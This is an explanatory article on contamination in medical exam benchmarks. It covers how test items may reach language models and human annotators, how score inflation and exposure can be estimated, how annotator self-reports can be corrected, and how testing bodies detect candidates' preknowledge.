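# Benchmark contamination in medical question banks: estimating whether annotators or models have seen the test items

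## Medical question banks and what it means to have seen an item

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid in medicine because researchers mostly score language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict text) on exam questions, and most of those questions are on public websites, so they may have ended up in a model's training data. Annotators, the people who answer, label or check the questions, may have seen them too. They are usually medical students and doctors, many of whom revised for their own exams with the same material. Their accuracy often serves as the human baseline for judging models, so having seen the questions before can distort both the human and the model scores.

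A score alone cannot show whether a person or model had already seen the items. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key.

The unit of analysis is the item, which is one question with its answer options and answer key. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) includes a short sample item from an Indian entrance exam. The question involves aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes.

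| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Stem | Which of the following ultrasound findings has the highest association with aneuploidy? |
| Option A | Choroid plexus cyst |
| Option B | Nuchal translucency |
| Option C | Cystic hygroma |
| Option D | Single umbilical artery |
| Answer key | C |

American licensing items are much longer. Their stems usually describe a patient in about a hundred words before the question. This length matters when looking for copies, because two writers could easily produce the same twelve-word stem independently but could hardly produce the same full patient history.

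### Where the benchmarks got their items

The best-known medical benchmark is MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built its English part, often called MedQA-USMLE, from questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). They scraped Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that sell or give away practice questions. They randomly split the resulting 12,723 questions, a mix of real exam questions and mock ones, into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. For copyright reasons, they also shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option per question, so a MedQA question differs slightly from the version on the practice site.

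MedMCQA is larger and has shorter items. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 questions for two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. It splits them by exam, with mock tests from websites and books in the train split and real exam questions, some dating from 1991, in the development and test splits.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) instead takes its questions from the titles of research articles, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The title is the stem, the abstract without its conclusion is the evidence, and the task is to answer yes, no or maybe. The test split has 500 items.

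MMLU is a general benchmark of 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, and that the Professional Medicine subject consists of USMLE practice questions. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) reports 272 of these in the test split. Medical studies usually add five more subjects, which *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) lists as clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, college biology and college medicine.

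*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced two newer sets. MedBullets holds 308 questions that the practice site of the same name linked to on X between April 2022 and December 2023. The JAMA Clinical Challenge holds 1,524 difficult real cases that a medical journal published as quizzes over a decade. The most demanding set is *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025). Zuo, Qu and colleagues started with 37,543 questions for the USMLE, its osteopathic counterpart, 17 specialty board exams and some image-based sources. They kept 4,460 and had language models reword them because the originals were public.

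These benchmarks are not fully independent, because MedQA, MedBullets, MedXpertQA and the Professional Medicine part of MMLU all draw on USMLE preparation material. Two of them took questions from the same practice site, although Chen and colleagues checked that none of their questions appears in MedQA. One large practice bank in a model's training data, or in a student's revision plan, could therefore affect scores on several benchmarks.

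### How an item reaches a student, and how it reaches a model

Students see items mainly by practising. MedXpertQA gives some idea of the scale, because its human baseline consists of examinees' recorded answers on the original question sites. Many questions have at least 500 responses, and some have up to 238,000. Doctors may see an item in a journal, as with the JAMA cases, without using a question bank. Candidates also write down questions from memory after an exam and pass them on to the next cohort. These recalled questions are useful when exams reuse material, and Pal and colleagues observe that individual exams tend to repeat similar questions periodically.

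The same people also work as annotators. For *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) had 36 physician trainees answer and annotate items sampled from MMLU, MedBullets, the JAMA Clinical Challenge and MedXpertQA. They chose trainees for their familiarity with exam preparation, and 81.8% of the annotators had already passed Step 1 of the USMLE. That familiarity also made it likely that they had seen some of the questions before.

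A model can pick up an item from the practice site, from a copy elsewhere on the web, or from the benchmark's own files, which researchers post on public platforms such as GitHub. Papers also print sample items with their answers. Developers often fine-tune medical models (train them further on a narrower set of examples) on the train splits of MedQA and MedMCQA. That is the intended use of train splits, but it becomes a problem if they contain near-copies of test items. For MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues guarded against this by measuring how many single-character edits separate each pair of questions and dropping from the development and test splits any question more than 90% similar to another. A thoroughly reworded copy would pass that filter. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates from MedQA and then split the rest at random, so questions that a practice site had written as variations on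 one case could end up in both the train and test splits.

People and models do not always encounter test items by the same routes. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used 2,173 self-assessment questions bought from the National Board of Medical Examiners, one of the two owners of the USMLE. A paywall keeps such questions from most web crawlers, but they are sold to exam candidates.

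### Four things that "seen before" can mean

A person or a model may have seen the exact item, a paraphrase or translation of it, the medical fact it tests, or only other questions in the exam's style. Published definitions of contamination differ in how many of these they include, and the estimated share of contaminated items can range from almost none to almost all depending on the definition.

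The exact item is the easy case, although "exact" should allow for small differences. Someone who answered the aneuploidy question in an app, with the options in another order, has seen it. The order can still affect whether a model benefits from having seen an item. After the MedQA options were shuffled, a model that had stored the words of the answer from the practice site would benefit, but one that had stored only the correct letter would not.

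Paraphrases and translations should count too, because seeing an item helps even when the wording differs. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), a study of models that read images and text, researchers had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each test question, picked the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original, and trained models on it. Scores on the original questions still rose. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. Their practical rule is to ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, which it would have for a Chinese translation of a USMLE item. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that some researchers count translation and even synonym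 substitution.

Question writers sometimes produce a variant of an item by changing one finding, such as a laboratory value, so that a different option becomes correct. The variant's wording closely copies the original, but remembering the original's answer would hurt performance on the variant. It seems best to count having seen the original as exposure and to allow its effect on the score to be negative.

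The broader definitions of contamination are hard to apply to the medical fact that an item tests. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leak of information that gives a signal for the correct label. Read literally, that includes a textbook chapter on prenatal ultrasound, but the paper later describes the leaked text as derived from the test set, which would exclude an independently written chapter. *DCR* (2025) goes further, and its lowest level of contamination covers training text that is only close in meaning to the benchmark. Its example pairs a benchmark sentence naming the 47th US president with a training sentence about who lost the election.

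Applied to medicine, this rule would count nearly everyone as contaminated. Jin and colleagues assembled 18 standard textbooks to accompany MedQA and asked two medical experts to check a sample of 100 English questions. The experts found enough evidence in the books to answer 88% of the questions. If a student who has read those books and answers correctly counts as contaminated, the term loses its meaning, because the exam is meant to test whether she learned what the books contain. The same goes for a model that learned the association between cystic hygroma and aneuploidy from a textbook.

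PubMedQA is an exception because it is meant to test reading evidence, whereas a licensing question also tests whether the solver knows the fact. It leaves out the conclusion of each abstract so that the solver has to reason from the reported results. But the full abstract is free to read on PubMed, and even the baseline model in the original paper, BioBERT, had trained on PubMed abstracts. A solver who remembers the conclusion can skip the reasoning. Angulo and colleagues say that prior access becomes contamination when it lets a solver score without using the ability the benchmark claims to measure. They classify cases like PubMedQA as a separate type because keeping the test questions private would not prevent them.

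Familiarity with exam style has the weakest claim to count as having seen an item. Candidates learn from thousands of practice questions how USMLE stems unfold and what distractors tend to look like, and a model learns much the same from fine-tuning on a train split. A score that depends heavily on these habits is a weaker measure of medical knowledge than it seems. That is a defect, but searching for copies of test items would not detect it, and human examinees have the same advantage.

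The term "exposure" is therefore best reserved for having seen the item or a close copy, including a reworded or translated version, before the evaluation. Having seen the source document needs separate treatment when the task is to work out what that document concludes, as in PubMedQA.

### From exposure to score inflation

Exposure means having encountered an item before, even if nothing was retained. A student may have forgotten a question they clicked through two years ago, and a model may have retained nothing from an item it saw once among trillions of words. Memorisation is the stored ability to reproduce the item or its answer. Score inflation is the part of a score that would vanish if no item had been seen before. A model can memorise an item perfectly without inflating its score, because it would have answered correctly anyway.

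A simple identity connects them. Let *s* be the share of items seen, *a* the accuracy on those items, and *a*₀ the accuracy on the same items had they been unseen. Then

inflation = *s* × (*a* − *a*₀)

The reported score is the average of accuracy on seen and unseen items, weighted by their shares. Without exposure, the unseen part stays the same and *a*₀ replaces *a* in the seen part, so the difference between the two scores is the expression above. Suppose a model has seen 30% of a benchmark and answers 97% of those items correctly. Inflation is 1.5 percentage points if it would have answered 92% of them correctly without having seen them, and 11.1 points if it would have answered only 60% correctly. The same exposure therefore inflates the score of a weak model with a good memory far more than that of a strong model.

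The identity assumes that seeing one item does not help with the others, which is roughly right for a large benchmark but less so for one with groups of related items. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe *a*₀. Using accuracy on the unseen items instead could overestimate inflation, because the items that circulate widely may well be classic ones that are easier for everybody. Accuracy on the unseen items would then be lower than *a*₀.

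### What a test of exposure can get wrong

Any method for finding seen items, whether a questionnaire for annotators or a statistical test on a model, misses some seen items and flags some unseen ones. Sensitivity is the share of seen items it flags, and specificity is the share of unseen items it leaves unflagged. The table shows an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 of them seen, under a method with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

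| | Seen before (100) | Not seen before (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |

The method flags 170 items, and more than half of those are false alarms, simply because unseen items are so much more common. Reporting 17% as the share seen would overstate the true 10%. If an auditor knows both error rates, the correction is easy:

share seen = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

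With the numbers above, this gives 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. But to know the error rates, the auditor needs some items whose history is certain, and these are scarce for commercial models.

How well an auditor can tell whether an item has been seen depends on what they can inspect. An auditor with the training data can search it for the item, but few developers release that data. Models with downloadable weights let the auditor inspect token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word or word piece, and check whether the exact wording of a stem is suspiciously predictable. For many commercial models, the auditor has only the answers. Angulo and colleagues conclude that probing such a model from outside cannot establish that an item was absent from its training data, and that the honest entry in a report is often "unknown". For people, the closest equivalent to training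 data would be a practice site's log of who answered which question. Without such a log, the auditor has to ask the annotators whether they have seen the item.

The newest MedQA results come from models whose prior exposure to the test items is hard to check. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, ran 28 model configurations on the full test split in October 2026 through a commercial gateway. Some of the models returned a probability for each of the four options, but these probabilities don't help in judging whether the stem was familiar. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best result, 96.86%, and the researchers state that they did not measure prior exposure. Other recent scores are close, including the 94.66% that two models reached in Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), *From Small to Large*.

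Jin and colleagues' best method scored 36.7% on MedQA in 2020. By 2024, Zuo and colleagues report, OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 96%, leaving little room for improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 of the 1,273 test items. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the benchmark, since the clinicians who reviewed the test split for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) found items with missing information or a wrong answer key. Vals AI has archived its *MedQA* leaderboard as saturated, and in April 2026 the top five models on it were within half a percentage point of one another. The leaderboard uses 2,000 questions drawn at random from MedQA, so half a point is ten questions. A model that had memorized the answers to ten questions it would otherwise have missed could move from fifth place to first.

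## Asking annotators which questions they have seen

The simplest way to find out whether annotators have seen a question before is to ask them. Hao and colleagues did this for MedPAIR, and their trainee annotators estimated that they had seen 8.6% of the items word for word before the study. That is low for people who had been revising for licensing exams with much the same material. But the figure comes from 29 people estimating from memory, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

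### What the MedPAIR trainees reported

MedPAIR compares the parts of a patient case that doctors find relevant with the parts that models rely on. Each of the 36 trainees read a case, picked an answer and then rated every sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. Hao and colleagues discarded the ratings of anyone who had answered wrongly, which left one to three sets of ratings per item. Trainees could skip questions they did not know the answer to, and on average they skipped 20.9%.

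The study has 2,000 items on its project page but 1,300 in the paper: 582 from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, 318 from MedXpertQA, 207 from MedBullets and 193 from MMLU. Hao and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in November 2025. The project page now also has an analysis of 933 items, but no new figures on prior exposure.

Before the study, all 36 trainees completed a survey about their background. It found that 52.8% knew collections of rare cases such as the JAMA Clinical Challenge, and 41.7% reportedly consulted them regularly. "Regularly" seems too strong, because in the table of individual answers, which lists 34 trainees, nobody chose anything stronger than "occasionally". The same table shows that most trainees were at least somewhat familiar with MedBullets, and eight were highly familiar with it. More than half of the group could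 therefore easily have seen questions from at least one of the four sources.

An annotator who knows a collection may still have read only a small part of it. MedPAIR drew on 1,034 JAMA cases, so a trainee who had read 50 of them would expect to recognise just under 5% of the JAMA items in the study, or about 2% of all its items.

After the study, 29 of the 36 trainees answered a question about the items themselves. On average, they estimated that they had encountered verbatim 8.6% of the questions they had labelled.

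The word "verbatim" makes this a narrow measure. Language models had reworded the MedXpertQA items, so a trainee who had practised the original version of one should have answered no. If the trainees took the word literally and each labelled the usual mix of sources, all of the reported exposure must come from the other three sources, where it amounts to 11.4% of items. It could be even more concentrated, since the same 8.6% would result if trainees had seen 54% of the MedBullets items and nothing else.

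### How uncertain the average is

The survey gives the standard deviation of the 29 answers as 0.2. This almost certainly means 20 percentage points. A standard deviation of 0.2 points would require 29 people to give nearly identical answers, and the survey also gives standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 for the trainees' predictions of accuracy, where only the larger reading makes sense. The standard error of the average is then

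20 / √29 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Rounding adds a little more doubt, because a standard deviation reported as 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. At the upper end of that range, the interval would run from zero to 18%.

The standard deviation is more than twice the average, and nobody can report less than 0%, so most trainees must have reported little or nothing while a few reported a lot. For example, if five trainees had answered 50% and the other 24 had answered zero, the average would be 8.6% and the standard deviation 19 points. The result would then depend heavily on which five people were sampled, and the usual formula for the interval would be only a rough guide.

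Seven trainees did not reply. The average for all 36 would be 6.9% if those seven had seen none of the items and 26.4% if they had seen all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but more ordinary differences would also matter. For example, if the seven had seen 20% of the items on average, the overall average would be 10.8%.

These calculations give every trainee equal weight, but a benchmark's users usually need the share of answers, or of items, affected by prior exposure, which can be different. Someone who labelled 150 items affects the data more than someone who labelled 30. Skipping can also raise the share of previously seen items among those labelled, because people are less likely to skip a question they remember. If the trainees skipped only unseen items, 8.6% of the labelled items would correspond to 6.8% of the items they were offered.

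The share of items that at least one annotator had seen is probably higher. With three annotators per item, each with an 8.6% chance of having met it independently of the others, the share would be

1 − (1 − 0.086)³ ≈ 23.6%

Medical students tend to use the same popular resources, so their exposure probably overlaps and the real figure would be lower. If all three had seen exactly the same items, it would be 8.6%.

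### Why people misreport what they have seen

Even a complete set of replies would contain errors, most obviously because annotators forget. People tend to forget the exact wording of a text sooner than its general meaning, so they may not know whether they have seen a question verbatim. A trainee might remember a case about a woman with back pain after starting a new job, but be unable to tell whether the sentences are the same.

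The opposite error is recognising something one has never seen. Psychologists can easily produce it in the laboratory with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, in which participants study a list of related words such as *bed*, *rest* and *dream*, and many later claim to have seen *sleep*, which was not on the list. Medical stems seem likely to cause the same mistake, since question writers assemble them from a limited stock of ages, symptoms, risk factors and laboratory values. One MedPAIR item describes a 29-year-old woman with five days of low back pain, a new job that involves much walking, no injury and no medication except oral contraceptives. Anyone who has practised questions about the lower back has read about similar patients.

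Memory researchers often describe recognition this way: items a person has seen feel more familiar on average than items they haven't, and the person answers "seen" whenever an item's familiarity exceeds some threshold. How often they miss seen items or wrongly claim unseen ones therefore depends partly on where they set the threshold. Suppose one annotator recognises 60% of seen items and correctly rejects 95% of unseen ones. If familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of item, a second annotator with an equally good memory but a more lenient threshold might recognise 73% and reject 90%. If both have seen the same 5% of the items, the first would report having seen about 8% and the second about 13%.

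Annotators may also have reasons to misreport what they have seen. Some will worry that admitting exposure looks like cheating, or that the researchers will discard the item and perhaps not pay for it. Others will claim to know more than they do. Survey researchers call this overclaiming, and they measure it by asking people which names or terms they recognise from a list of real and invented ones. They use claims to know the invented ones to estimate how readily a person says yes, and so separate this tendency from real knowledge.

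MedPAIR's post-study survey had no such check, but trainees did estimate their own accuracy in it. Their average estimate was 63.5%, while the group's measured accuracy was 48.3%. This isn't overclaiming of exposure, and the measured figure covers all 36 trainees. Still, the trainees were judging work they had just finished, and they overestimated their accuracy by about 15 points, which is more than the reported 8.6%.

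Asking for one overall percentage makes all of this worse. The paper has 1,300 items with one to three valid sets of ratings each, which works out to between 36 and 108 sets per trainee, not counting those that Hao and colleagues discarded. To give a good estimate, a trainee would have to recall dozens of long cases, decide which were familiar from before the study, and count them. People seldom do this. They are more likely to think of one or two striking cases and settle on a round number. By the time they are asked, the trainees have also studied every case sentence by sentence, which makes it harder to tell an old memory from one that the study created.

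### Surveys that ask about each item

Surveys that ask medical annotators which questions they have seen are hard to find, and the most useful comparisons come from neighbouring fields. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscience experts pairs of abstracts and asked them to tell the genuine abstract from a version with altered results. All the abstracts came from articles published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, so some of the experts could have read them. Luo and colleagues therefore asked after each item whether the expert had seen the study before, and at the end of the test they asked about cheating.

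*Imperfectly Imperfect*, a psychology study by Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), offers some evidence on how often people claim to have seen new questions. The researchers gave 473 adults two short tests of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. One was a published test that circulates widely online, and the researchers had put together the other themselves. At the end of the session, participants said for each question whether they had seen it before.

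| Question | Published test: reported as seen | New test: reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 5.3% |

On the new test, people answered "seen" 13.1% of the time on average, a higher rate than the MedPAIR trainees reported for public exam questions. Some of these answers may be true, since Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may circulate online. People who reported having seen a puzzle were also less likely to give the tempting wrong answer. On the third question, 13.0% of them gave that answer, compared with 49.8% of the others. This could mean that many of the reports were true, or that people who enjoy puzzles are both better at them and quicker to call them familiar.

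The table therefore gives only an upper limit on false recognition. If every report on the new test were false, specificity would average 86.9%, ranging from 68.4% on the first question to 95.1% on the third. The true values are higher. The large differences between questions suggest that no single specificity applies to a whole benchmark. Annotators would presumably make more false claims about a classic presentation of appendicitis than about an unusual case from a journal.

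### Correcting the reported share

The correction for a test with known error rates works for annotators' reports too. The reports consist of seen items that annotators recognise and unseen items that they wrongly claim to know:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If the MedPAIR trainees had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, solving this equation for the true share gives (0.086 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.036 / 0.55, or 6.5%. Nobody has measured these error rates for medical annotators, so it is better to use a range of values.

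| Specificity | True share if sensitivity is 40% | If 60% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.5% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| 98% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 8.5% |
| 95% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | below zero | below zero | below zero |

The share in the last row is negative, which is impossible, because annotators who wrongly claim 10% of unseen items would report 10% even if they had seen nothing, and the trainees reported less than that. The reported figure is therefore compatible with no verbatim exposure. At a specificity of 91.4%, false claims alone would account for the whole figure, and that specificity is well within the range consistent with the psychology study.

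Specificity matters so much because most items are unseen. Around the values in the worked example, a change of one percentage point in specificity moves the corrected share by 1.7 points. Forgetting also has a large effect, but it makes the reported share too low rather than too high. If trainees never claimed to have seen an unseen item and recognised only 40% of the seen ones, they had seen more than a fifth of the items.

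The correction also divides the standard error by the same 0.55, which raises it from 3.7 to 6.7 points. The 95% interval, which was 1% to 16%, becomes zero to about 20%. Even this wider interval assumes that the error rates are exactly right.

The formula is also hard to apply to MedPAIR because sensitivity and specificity describe yes-or-no answers about individual items, and the trainees gave a single percentage. The correction works only if that percentage is close to the share of items they would have marked as seen if asked about each one. Rounding, or a vivid memory of a few cases, would move the percentage away from that share. I think the table mainly shows how little we can conclude from the 8.6%, and I would not put much weight on any one cell.

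### Designing a better survey

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking a few short questions about each item after the annotator answers it and before the correct answer appears. The annotator has just read the case, so they don't have to reconstruct it later. Asking before they answer would be worse, because it would prompt them to search their memory, which might change the answer.

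| Question to the annotator | Answers to choose from |
|---|---|
| Have you met this question before today? | Yes, in these words; yes, the same case in other words; only similar cases; no; unsure |
| Where did you meet it? | Practice site (which one?); journal; course; questions that candidates recalled after an exam; elsewhere |
| Did you remember the answer? | Yes; partly; no |

The first question separates annotators who have seen the exact wording from those who have seen the same case in other words. Both count as exposure, but they involve different kinds of memory, and researchers can expect the second answer for a reworded set such as MedXpertQA. The "only similar cases" option is for annotators who vaguely remember a similar patient and might otherwise answer yes. Researchers can count the "unsure" answers first as seen and then as unseen, and report both results.

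Asking where the annotator saw the item lets researchers check some claims. If someone says they know a JAMA case from a practice site, researchers can look for it there. Not finding it doesn't disprove the claim, since sites remove and rewrite questions, but many such failures would suggest that the annotator is too quick to report recognising items. The third question is useful because a person can recognise a case without knowing what the answer was.

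The survey also needs foils, which are invented items that no annotator can have seen, like the invented names in an overclaiming test. Every claim to have seen a foil is false, so the share of foils that annotators don't claim to have seen directly estimates specificity. If 36 annotators each answered 20 foils and the true specificity were 95%, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points. That would add about 1.4 points of uncertainty to the corrected share in the worked example above. The real uncertainty would be larger, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

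Foils should use the same stock patients, length and answer format as the real items, since an odd-looking foil is easy to reject and would make specificity look too high. They also have to be new, which is hard to guarantee, as the puzzles in the psychology study show. A writer who invents a textbook case of appendicitis may well come close to a question already on some practice site, so researchers should search for near-copies before using a foil. Even then, foils will give a more reliable error rate for annotators' claims to have seen the exact wording than for claims to have seen the same case.

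To estimate sensitivity, researchers need items that the annotators have definitely seen, because foils can't show how often annotators forget. The best source would be an annotator's history on a practice site, shared with permission, which would show what they had answered and when. Failing that, researchers could give annotators practice questions some weeks before the study and mix a few of them into the task. This would probably overestimate how well annotators remember questions, because most real exposure happened months or years earlier.

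Finally, annotators should know in advance that reporting exposure won't affect their pay, and that the researchers want to keep the seen items in the data and analyse them separately. This is easy to do and removes the most obvious reason for hiding exposure.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Guidance on human baselines has improved recently, but prior exposure is still easy to overlook. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines need more rigour and transparency, and they offer a checklist for reporting them. The workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, 2025), reviews 113 existing baselines and finds shortcomings in their methods.

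*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question on which checks estimate prior exposure to benchmark content "or close variants", and another on how the evaluators made the baseline comparable with the system under test. The exposure question appears beside items about models gaming a test or noticing that they are in one, so evaluators will probably answer it only for the model. Its wording also allows them to answer it for the annotators.

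*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, sets a lower minimum. If an evaluation has a human baseline, developers must state how much time participants had and which resources they could use. The standard warns that poorly motivated or poorly chosen participants can make the baseline too low, which makes a model look riskier than it is. Prior exposure can cause the opposite error. If doctors score well partly because they remember the questions, a model that matches them on unfamiliar cases could appear to perform worse than they do.

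## How prior exposure changes human scores and labels

Having seen a question before barely helps people unless they have also learned the answer. Certification boards have good data on this because many candidates who fail an exam retake it and sometimes see the same questions again. Among family doctors, having seen a question before raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. When a medical school in Berlin began publishing its exam questions with the answers, later students scored 11 points higher on the questions it reused.

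### Candidates who see the same question twice

*The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) followed 988 candidates who took the certification exam of the American Board of Family Medicine twice in one year. The exam had two versions that shared 99 questions. Each candidate got one version at random for the first attempt and the other for the second, so everyone's second exam mixed questions they had seen with questions they had not. This let the researchers separate the benefit of having seen particular questions from general improvement.

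They measured ability with the Rasch model, in which the probability *p* of a correct answer depends only on the candidate's ability and the item's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

On this scale, which is measured in logits, candidates improved by an average of 0.187 between attempts. They did about equally well on shared and unshared questions on the first attempt, but on the second their estimated ability was 0.029 logits higher on the shared ones. If candidates would otherwise answer a question correctly 60% of the time, an extra 0.029 logits raises that to 60.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60.3% to 61.1%. The general improvement raises it by more than four percentage points.

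A few people could still have gained a lot even though the average gain was small. The researchers worry about candidates who memorise questions, look up the answers and then resit. If 5% of the candidates accounted for the whole effect, each would have gained 0.58 logits on the shared questions, enough to raise a score from 60% to 73%.

Most other studies also found that exposure alone has little effect on scores. *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* (2015) found that candidates who resat the identical exam gained no more than those who got a different version of equal difficulty. Tang and Schultz (2020), in *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items*, reviewed more than a dozen studies of resits and found little sign of an unfair advantage. In their own data, from a licensing exam with long simulated work tasks, candidates' estimated ability rose slightly more on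 reused tasks than on new ones. The difference was larger for people who had waited longer between attempts. Tang and Schultz take this as evidence that memory was not the cause, since memory should fade, but a longer wait also leaves more time to look up answers.

One reason for the small benefit is that people repeat their mistakes. *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance* (Babcock and Siegel, 2022) compared 4,737 ordinary repeat candidates for a medical imaging certification exam with 683 people who had passed, then given up or lost their credential, and retaken the exam a median of 9.8 years later.

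| First answer, then second answer | Ordinary repeat candidates | Candidates regaining a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| Right, wrong | 11.0% | 17.2% |
| Wrong, right | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, wrong | 22.2% | 9.5% |
| Net change in accuracy | +5.6 points | −7.9 points |

Neither net change isolates the effect of exposure, because the table has no new questions for comparison. The first group had mostly failed, partly through bad luck, and would probably have done somewhat better the second time anyway. The repeated errors are more informative. When ordinary repeat candidates got a question wrong twice, they chose the same wrong option 67.8% of the time, about double the rate expected from random guessing among three wrong options. The figure was still 65.7% after a gap of many years. These candidates seem to have held stable misconceptions that seeing the question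 again did not correct.

Hints about an item's topic may not be enough to improve later scores. *Can Item Keyword Feedback Help Remediate Knowledge Gaps?* tested whether giving trainee doctors keywords for exam items would help them on a later exam, and found no evidence that it did. Trainees who missed an item twice chose the same wrong option 58% of the time.

### When students can study the answers

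The Berlin school, the Charité, collected all exam papers and kept the answer keys private until autumn 2017, when it began putting the keys online and letting students take their papers home. It also kept reusing old questions. Appelhaus, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Feedback, fairness, and validity*, used this policy change to compare 10,148 uses of exam items over five terms.

Unpublished questions were one percentage point harder when the school reused them, which is practically no change. Questions it had published before reusing them became 11 percentage points easier, and students answered 83% of them correctly. Students must have answered about 72% correctly on first use, so publication turned roughly two in five of the wrong answers into right ones. Only 4.8% of the examinees were resitting, so most must have got the questions from earlier students' papers or the published material.

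The 11-point gain is an average over everyone who took the exam, including students who never looked at the old papers. The gain was presumably larger for those who had studied a particular question. Appelhaus and colleagues point out that each exam drew on about 2,000 possible items, far too many for most students to memorise, and they expect a bigger effect where the question bank is smaller. Some of the gain may also be real learning, since working through an old question on heart failure teaches a student something about the condition.

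Exam questions can leak without being officially published. *Re-using questions in classroom-based assessment*, by Appelhaus and colleagues, tracked questions at a Canadian medical school over five years and reported that they became easier with each reuse. However, *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* found that reused questions in a British exam for physicians were about as difficult the second and third time.

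Medical annotators are often more like the Berlin students than the resit candidates. Practice sites normally show the correct answer and an explanation after each question, so someone who has practised an item there has probably seen the answer. They may have forgotten it, though, and unlike the Berlin students, they had no reason to memorise it for a particular test.

### How testing bodies detect preknowledge

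Testing bodies use the term "preknowledge" when candidates have studied live exam questions, often with answers, before the exam. Invigilators can't see this cheating because it happens beforehand. In 2010 the American Board of Internal Medicine suspended the certifications of 139 physicians for soliciting or sharing its questions through preparation courses. In *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data Using Conditional Scaling*, Toton and Maynes (2019) explain the main ways to find such candidates in exam data.

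A fast correct answer is the most intuitive sign of prior exposure, because someone who remembers a long patient case doesn't need to read it closely. Toton and Maynes compare a candidate's time on each item with the times of people without preknowledge who got the same result, right or wrong. They tested this on 93 undergraduates taking a maths test, whom they randomly assigned to study none of the items beforehand, half of them, or half of them with the correct answers. Grouping the students by this measure separated those with preknowledge from the rest with 97% accuracy.

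That result is impressive, but these students had prepared for exactly this test, and the method needs a comparison group that has definitely not seen the items. Seeing a question in an earlier exam may not detectably change how long a candidate takes to answer it. Among Babcock and Siegel's ordinary repeat candidates, the average time per question changed by less than a second, while individual changes had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds.

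A second method compares a person's scores on exposed and fresh items. Suppose a candidate answers 54 of 60 leaked questions correctly, but only 36 of 60 fresh ones of the same difficulty. If the candidate were equally good at both, with an overall accuracy of 75%, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

The actual gap is 30 points, or 3.8 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck.

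This method requires the testing body to know which questions leaked, and it may be wrong. In one widely studied licensing exam, the testing programme believed that 64 of the 170 questions had leaked, but *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) warns that the programme may have missed others. Leaked questions among the supposedly fresh ones make the gap smaller. In simulations described by Toton and Maynes, one method still worked when 15% of the supposedly fresh questions had leaked, but failed at 30%.

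Response patterns can also help identify leaked items. If some candidates have studied the same ten questions, they will tend to get all ten right, and answers to those questions will correlate more strongly than the candidates' ability can explain. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, combined this correlation with changes in each item's difficulty and in how well it separates strong from weak candidates. In a simulation where 10% of candidates knew 11 of 80 items, the method found all 11 and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, or about three or four items.

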